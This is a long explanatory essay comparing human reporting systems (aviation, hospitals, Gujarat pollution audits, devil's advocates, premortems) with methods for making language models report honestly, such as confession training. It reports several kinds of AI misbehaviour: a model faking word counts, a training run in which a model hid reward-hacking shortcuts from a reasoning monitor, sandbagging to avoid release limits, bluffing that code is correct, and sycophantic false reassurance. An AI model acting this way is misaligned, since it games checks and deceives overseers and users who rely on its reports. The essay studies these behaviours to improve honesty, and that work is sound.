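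NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names, so the protection mainly covers honest mistakes that caused no serious harm.

The number of reports such a system receives doesn't show on its own whether the system works, because it depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and pilots report 10% of them, or 100. Reports would rise to 160 if flying became safer, with 800 incidents, and pilots reported 20% of them, but also if flying became more dangerous, with 1,600 incidents, and pilots still reported 10%. AOPA adds that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, so a stricter enforcement policy could also produce more reports.

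The reports are still useful for finding out what goes wrong, such as a confusing procedure at one airport, but less useful for urgent news about a particular project. With such an office, the engineer's company could learn that teams often conceal failed tests, but the manager still wouldn't know about Friday because the office would have removed the identifying details.

### Hospital units with more errors

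Edmondson (1996) encountered the same counting problem in hospitals in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors.

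Units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching tended to have higher rates of detected errors (a rank correlation of 0.74). The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Sicker patients don't explain the relationship, because adjusting for the severity of illness slightly strengthened it.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. The nurse manager of the most open unit considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit, who had hurt a patient, said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

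How the errors came to light also fits this explanation. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with those that also appeared in the charts. If good coaching led to more mistakes, the two figures should have been similar. With only eight units, though, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Edmondson also accepted that the study could not separate errors made from errors detected, so it can't show whether open units are safer.

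A hospital that rewarded managers for low error counts might reward those who frighten their staff out of reporting errors. AI developers could make a similar mistake. If a new agent admits to more failures than its predecessor, it may be failing more often or hiding less, and developers need an independent record of its work to tell which.

### What managers can do

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much the teams said they engaged in learning behavior, such as asking questions and admitting mistakes. It accounted for 35% when managers outside the team rated that behavior. The lower figure is safer to rely on, since people who like their team may rate it highly on everything.

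One team that stained furniture used to respond to criticism by looking for a fault to hold against the critic. Later, its members thanked anyone who pointed out drips on a finished part. But Edmondson studied a single company and surveyed its teams only once, so feeling safe may have been a result of some teams' success rather than a cause of it.

In a 2007 study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain, James Detert and Ethan Burris found that employees with more open managers spoke up more, apparently because they felt safer doing so. Morrison warns in *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014) that openness may not be enough, because many people learn early in life that challenging a superior is dangerous. They may keep quiet out of habit even when their manager is approachable.

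To test whether a manager's behavior makes employees feel safer, Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, randomly assigned some leaders to ask for feedback and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, only sharing criticism had raised psychological safety. Interviews suggested that asking for feedback hadn't worked because leaders sometimes became defensive or didn't act on it, and employees noticed. Sharing criticism seemed to work because it publicly committed leaders to being open, and their employees responded with criticism of their own. The engineer's manager could try this by telling the team, "My boss says I promise dates before I've asked anyone whether we can meet them."

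Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran a much larger trial with over 1,000 teams at a healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with employees about either the employees' personal needs or their tasks. Meetings about personal needs raised psychological safety, while those about tasks did so only in teams where it was already moderate. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, the researchers measured the effect with two survey questions, one of them about whether employees felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues.

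Both experiments measured how safe people felt, not how many problems they disclosed. Someone can say in a survey that the team is a safe place to speak and still answer "It's tight, but we're getting there" when a project is in trouble.

### A separate score for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of rewarding a model for admitting what it did wrong. The training has four steps:

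1. The model answers the user's request. A reward for the answer combines the usual considerations, such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety.
2. A system message, meaning an instruction from the developer instead of the user, asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and says whether it followed each. It also lists anything it was unsure about.
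3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting to a cheat raises this score if the admission is accurate.
4. Training applies this score only to the confession. The answer keeps the score it earned, whatever the model admits afterwards.

In one example, the user asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make it look as though it had kept count, but in its confession it reported that it had not met the requirement.

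Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that can fool the judge of its answers may still confess honestly, because admitting a fault is usually easier than defending it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time. If each pass earns one point, training favors the cheat. The model must then write a confession. Denying the cheat might fool the judge half the time, but pointing to the line of code that cheats might satisfy the judge 80% of the time. Training on the confession's score alone therefore favors admission, which earns 0.8 points on average, over denial, which earns 0.5.

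Suppose the model also lost its points for the answer when it admitted the cheat. Admission would still earn 0.8 points in total, but denial would earn 1 point, with 0.5 for the answer and 0.5 for the confession. The model would score higher by denying the cheat, which is why keeping the two scores separate matters.

OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model increasingly fooled the judge with its answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Once the model had pointed out a sentence with the wrong number of words, even this judge could check it.

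### What the confessions missed

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke the instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misconduct if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

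According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realized its mistake. Confession training therefore works better against concealment than against unnoticed mistakes. An agent that didn't notice it had left three files unopened can honestly omit them from its confession, though having to list every instruction might prompt it to check.

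Barak and colleagues followed up with a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed a particular requirement, rather than that it was unsure whether it had done anything wrong. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because its reports were already mostly accurate.

Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay within the limit. An employee might similarly admit that a report is late but not that they delayed it deliberately.

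A confession also covers only what the model is asked to report. Barak and colleagues compared confessions with a model's written reasoning, which developers can search for signs of misconduct as the model works. An automated monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some tests the confession helped. Many of these tests were about whether a hint had influenced an answer, which a model would not necessarily confess as a fault.

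The argument that honesty is easier is also incomplete. A judge can quickly check an admission such as "the third sentence has 15 words," but checking "I followed every instruction" takes as much work as checking the answer itself. A more capable model might learn which faults the judge tends to miss and confess only to the others. OpenAI describes its experiments as a small-scale proof of concept, so they don't show whether confessions would stay honest after much longer training.

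### An accidental penalty for openness

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so being open lowered the model's score. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

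Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not form part of any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

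If the 26% rise means that there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, the number of silent ones rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46, while the number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The much larger drop in shortcut-related terms may mean that the model wrote less about each shortcut, or that it stopped discussing shortcuts it had considered and rejected.

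In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open. It is weaker evidence that the penalty also made the model take more shortcuts, because models can discover new shortcuts as training goes on, and the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote.

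Nobody had asked Google's model to account for its conduct, so its written reasoning was not a confession. But in both cases, the number of admissions depended on whether they lowered the model's score. OpenAI's model made more of them when there was no penalty, and Google's made fewer once there was one.

### A promise to pilots and a reward for models

The aviation system and confession training have a similar structure:

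| | Aviation reporting | Confession training |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the admission | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter | A separate reward model, which does not score the answer |
| Protection | The FAA may not use the report for enforcement | The confession never lowers the answer's score |
| Benefit of admitting a fault | A possible waiver of the penalty | A higher score for the confession |
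| Faults not covered | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and incompetence | None |
| If the fault comes to light another way | The FAA can still record a violation | The answer can still receive a low score |

They affect the person or the model differently, however. A pilot has to decide whether to report before knowing what will happen. The FAA's promise therefore works only if pilots have heard of it and believe it, and a single leak could stop thousands of pilots from reporting even though they had never had trouble themselves.

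Rewards and penalties can change a model's behavior in training even if it doesn't know about them or trust the developer. Training makes accurate admissions more common if they earn higher scores, and makes admissions rarer if they lose points, even if the developer promised not to penalize them or, as at Google, did not intend to. A company that secretly punished employees for their "anonymous" reports might keep receiving candid ones until somebody found out, but a developer who penalized admissions in training would begin to change the model immediately.

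Telling an assistant in its instructions that it won't be blamed is closer to what the trials with managers tested. In Luo and colleagues' simulated offices, a supervisor's protective messages reduced substandard work only slightly, but the experiment did not test a specific promise of immunity, so we don't yet know whether one would work. There is better evidence for making a model more candid by changing its reward than by reassuring it.

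### Whether amnesty encourages faults

A pilot who knows that a report will prevent a fine might take more risks. The FAA guards against this by excluding deliberate violations and waiving the penalty only for people with a clean record over the previous five years. Psychological safety has a similar danger. In 2011, Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis found that teams inclined to judge actions by their results were more likely to cheat when members felt safe with one another.

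Confession training has no such exclusions, so a model that cheats on purpose keeps the points it gained. It shouldn't gain anything beyond those points, because the score for the confession applies only to the confession. But the original incentive to cheat remains. In the programming example, cheating succeeds 50% of the time and an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. In the experiment with the weak judge, cheating increased even as the confessions improved.

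Training the confession could also affect the answer, and vice versa, because the same internal settings produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by using a small add-on to the model for honest reporting. The developer switches the add-on off while the model writes its ordinary answers, so training it can't make those answers better or worse.

A developer who reads a confession of cheating may be tempted to lower the answer's score. That would penalize candor again and might teach the model to hide its faults, as in Google's accident. Fixing the cause, as the FAA does with a hazard, would be safer. If confessions reveal that a judge can't count words, the developer can replace the judge with a program that can. The cheat then no longer raises the score, and no confession has lost any points. Developers would also have to avoid choosing which version of a model to release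 by how little it confesses, since that would favor the less candid versions.

### Whether the user finds out

A confession is a separate output that the model writes after its answer when prompted by a system message. OpenAI found that models sometimes admitted in the confession what they had hidden in the answer. An assistant trained this way could therefore tell the manager in the billing example that Friday looks good, then report to its developer that it had left out eleven failed tests.

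This is less of a problem in aviation, where the people who need the information are mostly those who write the procedures and fly the next aircraft. The manager, however, needs the information before Friday. Confessions would help the manager only if the company that runs the assistant requested one after each important answer and passed on any admission, or had the assistant correct its answer before sending it.

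Practice at confessing might also make models' ordinary answers more honest. *Split Personality Training* cites Anthropic research that found an effect in the other direction, where training models to be more honest in ordinary conversation also improved their reports about themselves. But OpenAI's models could be candid in one output while misleading in the other.

Showing confessions to users could also undermine the protection that makes the confessions honest. A manager who reads "I left out eleven failed tests" may give the answer a thumbs-down. If the developer then trains on that rating, the admission will have lowered the answer's score after all.

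## Trials of changing who judges a report and when

Confession training adds a judge for the admission but doesn't change how the answer is judged. A more direct remedy is to change who judges the answer, or to have the judge wait until the outcome is known. The best evidence that this changes what people report comes from a trial with pollution auditors in India.

### Auditors chosen and paid by polluters

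Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required a yearly environmental audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports illegal pollution may lose a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many auditors were not even taking the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers and the regulator tried out a different system on 473 plants, randomly assigning about half of them to it for two years. It made four changes:

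- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

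The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors. Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, reduced their pollution the most.

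In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution when the plant wasn't paying them. The difference between the systems therefore wasn't just because more honest auditors had signed up for the new one.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If repeat measurements were the only change, auditors would still gain customers by being known as lenient. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further.

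### Users as paying clients

A user who rates an assistant's answers is in a similar position to a plant that pays its auditor. If the developer trains on the ratings, the manager's thumbs-up for "Friday looks good" works like a fee for a favorable report. The changes in Gujarat have rough counterparts in training:

| Gujarat | Training |
|---|---|
| The plant can't choose its auditor | None, since users can switch to another assistant |
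| A central fund pays the auditor | Someone other than the user decides the reward |
| Colleges repeat some of the readings | The developer rechecks a sample of graded answers |
| Accurate readings earn a bonus | The reward depends on the outcome or a known answer |

The first row shows a limit on what training can do. Even if a company uses no user ratings in training, it may still worry that candid answers will drive customers to a rival.

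Users also differ from the plants because false reports can hurt them. A plant's operators knew that it was polluting and gained if the regulator believed otherwise, but a manager who believes a false report about Friday will be embarrassed in front of a customer. Users therefore have a good reason to penalize false reassurance, as long as they discover it before giving their rating.

### Rating the answer after the outcome

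In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters learn the outcome before giving their ratings. They trained assistants for a simulated shop where a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see the specifications of three televisions, but the customer had to ask about them.

A language model played the customer. In ordinary preference training, the customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the researchers' method, the customer first decided what to buy and learned whether it met the requirement, then compared the conversations. The assistant could still persuade the customer to buy the wrong television, but its claims could not change whether that television had 8K resolution in the simulation.

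When customers rated immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. The value was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, and up to 1 if it did, depending on the price. One assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. The version trained on later ratings said none did.

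The researchers then had 200 people use one assistant or the other:

| | Immediate ratings | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with the two assistants at the end of the conversation, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. The false reports here were also closer to withheld bad news than those in most tests of sycophancy, because the customer was hoping for something rather than expressing an opinion. Training on later ratings made little difference on a separate test of sycophancy. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on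 later ones (lower is better).

The outcome was easy to simulate in the shop because the specifications stated whether a television had 8K resolution. For the billing system, a simulator would have to predict whether the team could repair eleven failures by Friday. If its predictions were too optimistic, the assistant would learn to be too optimistic as well. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

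A developer could instead wait for the real outcome, but outcomes depend partly on luck. If an assistant correctly gives releases a 90% chance of going well, about one in ten will still go badly, and a rater may mark the assistant down for it. Judging many forecasts together would reduce this problem.

Some outcomes never become known. A person who takes an assistant's advice to stay in a job can't find out how the other job would have gone, so they can rate the advice only by how good it seems. Prendergast's workers become yes-men in the same situation.

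### Answers that a program can check

If a program can check an answer, nobody has to wait for an outcome to judge it. In mathematics or programming, a model can earn its reward for being right regardless of what the user believes, so agreeing with a mistaken user lowers its reward. This method is only as reliable as the program's checks.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a case in which the program can confirm bad news but not good news. A model must judge whether a piece of code is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the code fails, a test can confirm the claim. No test can confirm "correct", because the code might still fail on an untested input. The model therefore earns the reward for answering "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug.

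Suppose the tests miss a bug, and the model finds a failing input 30% of the time it looks for one. The model then earns the reward 30% of the time by answering "buggy" and every time by answering "correct", so training can teach it to bluff. A report on the billing system has the same asymmetry, because one failed test can show the system isn't ready, but no number of passed tests can prove it is.

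*Honesty Is a Race* predicts that raising the reward for "buggy" too much, in order to discourage bluffing, will lead the model to call working code buggy as well. The paper also found that two reward schemes with the same average reward at the start of training can produce opposite behavior, so comparing average rewards in advance does not reliably predict whether a model will bluff.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that a model's reward can keep rising while its answers become less correct. In general, developers can't detect this from the information training produces, just as a regulator who reads only audit reports can't tell whether a plant is clean or its auditor is lenient. Their solution, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, is for the developer to check some of the answers separately and use the results to adjust the training. In their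 experiments, one of them with a language model, checking only some of the answers was enough to reduce the wrong answers accepted by the grading program and increase correct answers.

Checkable rewards also do little for questions of opinion, on which OLMo 3 became more agreeable during a stage built around them.

### Judges with no stake in the answer

No program can check most advice, so a person or a model has to judge it. The simplest way to copy Gujarat's central fund would be to have strangers rate the answers instead of the people who asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment tentatively supports this.

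Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture that using independent raters would make models less sycophantic. To test it, researchers would randomly assign each pair of answers to be rated by either the person who asked the question or a stranger, then train otherwise identical models on the two sets of ratings. Using strangers would not remove the bias entirely, because they may share the user's mistake or like a supportive tone.

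Experts are less likely to share the mistake. For example, OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update that ordinary users seemed to like. But that is one incident, and experts have opinions too. If they rate essays or political answers by those opinions, the assistant will learn to express them, though it will be less likely to change its view from one user to the next.

A language model that scores answers can be biased even though it has no stake in them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave a higher score to agreeing with it between 24% and 63% of the time.

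The reward models also penalized uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the share of comparisons it won against a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to give a confident "Friday" rather than a doubtful "probably not Friday". The scores were also weakly related to writing style, so a reward model may favor answers that sound like a particular language model.

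### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a judge favors agreement, the developer can keep the judge and correct its scores. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier, called a linear probe, to recognize sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then calculated a new score for each answer:

New score = original score − λ × sycophancy score

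where λ sets the size of the penalty. They tested it by asking a model for feedback on 300 poems. The user said "I really like the poem" in one version, "I really dislike the poem" in another, and gave no opinion in a third. The model wrote up to 32 replies, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score.

Choosing from more replies made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original scores and less under the new ones. This was encouraging, but the researchers used the new scores only to select replies, not to train the model. The test also could not show whether the penalty would suppress agreement with people who were right, because users can hardly be wrong about whether they like a poem.

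Shapira and colleagues later calculated the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy on a question where the user is wrong:

λ = max{0, ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β}

As before, β is how strongly training favors higher reward. The quantity m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers that the model would have given before this stage, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers.

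In the earlier example, the agreeing reply had a reward advantage of 0.41, and training with β = 5 raised agreement with a false belief from 20% to 65%. If all agreeing replies have this advantage, ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) is 5 × 0.41 and the penalty is 0.41. The penalty exactly cancels the advantage, so training leaves agreement at 20% instead of raising it to 65%.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows which users are wrong. The developer can know this for training questions with known answers, but the assistant must then learn to make the same distinction on questions without them. The calculation also assumes a reliable way to detect agreement. An assistant might learn to avoid saying "yes, Friday" and instead list only the finished features, which encourages the manager just as much. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty.

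Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models using a reward with five parts. One part penalized agreement, and the others rewarded resisting pressure, following the evidence supplied, keeping a consistent position and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models, by up to 17 points on a separate test in which the user suggests an answer. Without the reward for correctness, a model could score well by contradicting everyone.

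### Models that stop listening

Fein and colleagues provide a warning about penalties. They found the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished agreement with the user from disagreement, removed it, and had the reward model score the answers again. They did not punish an assistant during training, so it is inaccurate to summarize their result as a model that was punished for agreeing with wrong users and began to disagree with everything.

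This reduced justified agreement much more than it reduced sycophancy. Averaged over the five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate at which they switched to a user's wrong answer fell from 44% to 38%, while the rate at which they switched from a mistake to a user's correct answer fell from 51% to 27%. In the worst case, on school mathematics, one reward model's acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%, but its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 76% to 89%, so it was not simply rejecting every suggestion.

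The researchers conclude that agreement is mixed up with useful information inside the reward model, so removing one damages the other. A similar problem appears when developers train the assistant itself.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers when the user objected without evidence. They measured how often the models gave in to such objections, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer when given a note with good evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training made Llama 3.1 give in 33 percentage points less often. But it made the model correct its mistakes 54 points less often when the note was presented as a reference, and 49 points less often when the user presented it as their own view.

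The same model did improve at both skills on questions about obscure people and things, where it gave in 42 points less often and corrected its mistakes about 10 points more often. Training models on both skills together also helped, although in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set they still failed to improve at both. Qwen3, which rarely gave in before training, gave in more often on all four question sets after the training meant to prevent it.

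*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) suggests that the training method affects how often models accept correct suggestions. On questions they had first answered wrong, models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27 to 47% of correct suggestions. Models trained with reinforcement learning on their reasoning accepted 65 to 80%, and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

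Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy inside a model also suppressed its ability to correct itself, and that the size of this effect depended on how much the model could write before answering. When a model had room to reason, even a bare objection such as "Are you sure?" could lead it to find its own mistake.

A developer who measures only how often a model gives in will miss this damage and may count it as progress. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models that seemed less sycophantic also tended to be less willing to revise their answers when there was good reason to. They recommend measuring both. Otherwise the manager may get an assistant that correctly refuses to promise Friday but still refuses after the team has repaired all eleven failures.

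### Taking the user's opinion out

If Prendergast's model applies to assistants, removing the user's opinion from the question should make the answer more honest, even if the judge stays the same.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that statements drew more sycophancy than questions did. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the tests used 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, and agreement bias fell by 24% when statements became questions. In the billing example, "Friday is looking good, isn't it?" could become "What release date does this log support?"

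Rewording the question can reduce a kind of sycophancy that changing the judge may not. Base models already defer to claims in the question, so better raters would not remove the cause, but rewording removes the claim. Some of the effect may remain, because Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option also influenced base models, and a reworded question such as "Will it be ready on Friday?" still mentions Friday.

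A question can also contain an opinion. For example, "Why is Friday realistic?" assumes that Friday is realistic. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models with wording that took a view for granted, and found sycophancy across moral judgements, preferences and debates. Simply telling the models not to be sycophantic could make matters worse. The instruction made a Llama model agree more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user. Removing the opinion from the question therefore seems safer than telling the assistant to ignore it.

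Removing too much from a user's message causes other problems. The sentence "I think Friday is fine, because two more engineers start tomorrow" contains evidence as well as an opinion, and an assistant that discards all of it will give a worse forecast. Someone choosing a holiday wants the assistant to know what they like. Rewording also can't easily help once the user has objected to an answer, because the assistant has to know what the objection is.

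### Questions without an answer key

All of these remedies are hardest to apply to questions of taste and conduct. If a user asks whether they treated their sister badly, no program can check the reply, the outcome may never show whether it was right, and an independent judge brings their own moral views.

Comparing a model's answers to opposite opinions can still reveal whether it is following the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse. Together, these results show that the model favored books, although the first alone would look like sycophancy. On the topics where the model was sycophantic, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average.

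Developers could reward a model for giving the same verdict regardless of which side of a dispute is asking, without having to know which verdict is right. But a model that always blamed the sister in a family dispute would receive the full reward even when she was not at fault.

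## Trials of asking for disagreement

When nobody can check a plan in advance, an organization can still ask someone to argue against it. A manager might say to a team member, "Tell me why we can't ship on Friday." Someone who argues against a plan on request, whatever they think of it, is a devil's advocate. The request should make bad news easier to deliver because objecting becomes part of the job.

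### Appointing a devil's advocate

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis is the usual evidence for using a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. The evidence comes from experiments, so it can't show whether an employee with a career to protect would object as freely as a volunteer.

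In a rival technique called dialectical inquiry, the critic also has to propose an alternative plan. According to the management researcher Richard Cosier, several field studies supported dialectical inquiry but were not conclusive, and other findings suggested that a devil's advocate might work better. If so, the manager could learn what is wrong with the Friday date without asking anyone to argue for another one.

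Critics can argue only from the information they have. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy in groups facing a "hidden profile", where members start with different information and cannot identify the best option until they pool it. Devil's advocacy improved the groups' decisions, but the researchers warned that it might help less in stronger hidden profiles. They recommended it only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, whose members are probably the least likely to stay silent.

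The Friday decision has a hidden profile if only the engineer has read the test log. A devil's advocate from the sales team could argue that Friday is too soon, but wouldn't know about the eleven failures in the log. The exercise would help only if it led the engineer to mention them.

### Sincere dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favored a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was the dissenter's true opinion, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical and written in advance. Participants then listed their thoughts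 about the case.

The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for the view they already held, possibly because they didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed and may have assumed that everyone privately agreed with them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared participants who knew that the devil's advocate held the assigned view, participants who knew that he or she didn't, and participants who weren't told. The measure this time was the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced, and a sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

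The devil's advocate who was known to hold the assigned view is the most informative case, because that person was sincere and still had less effect. The assignment itself therefore seems to have weakened the dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real conviction stimulates other people's thinking, but you can't argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth adds that even a dissenter who turns out to be wrong frees others to challenge the majority.

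These results don't contradict Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began. A manager should therefore invite someone who doubts the Friday date to speak, and appoint a critic only if they can't find such a person.

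Evidence from companies is less clear, even for sincere disagreement. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles on managers who disagree over strategy, begins from the lack of consistent findings in four decades of research.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, everyone involved in planning a project acts as a critic. The psychologist Gary Klein, who promotes the exercise, argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that projects often fail because people are reluctant to voice reservations while planning. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and then they take turns reading one aloud, starting with the project manager. An engineer who writes "the tests were failing on Wednesday" is doing what the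 manager asked by raising the problem.

In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, from a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. A previously silent team member said the algorithms would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

The method has less research support than its reputation suggests. Klein's article cites only one study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. Participants gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Klein describes this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but Collins points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones might have been useless.

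Later experiments mostly measured confidence, and losing confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people thought. In a 2010 study that Collins describes, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a plan for handling a university security breach. Groups in a second experiment did no better than individuals.

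A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is more useful because it assessed the risks people found. They gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers 45 minutes to find problems with a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams did either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming, and a panel scored their lists without knowing which method they had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the serious problems that people had missed in the real case the exercise was based on. However, each team had four to six people, so there were only about 17 to 25 teams.

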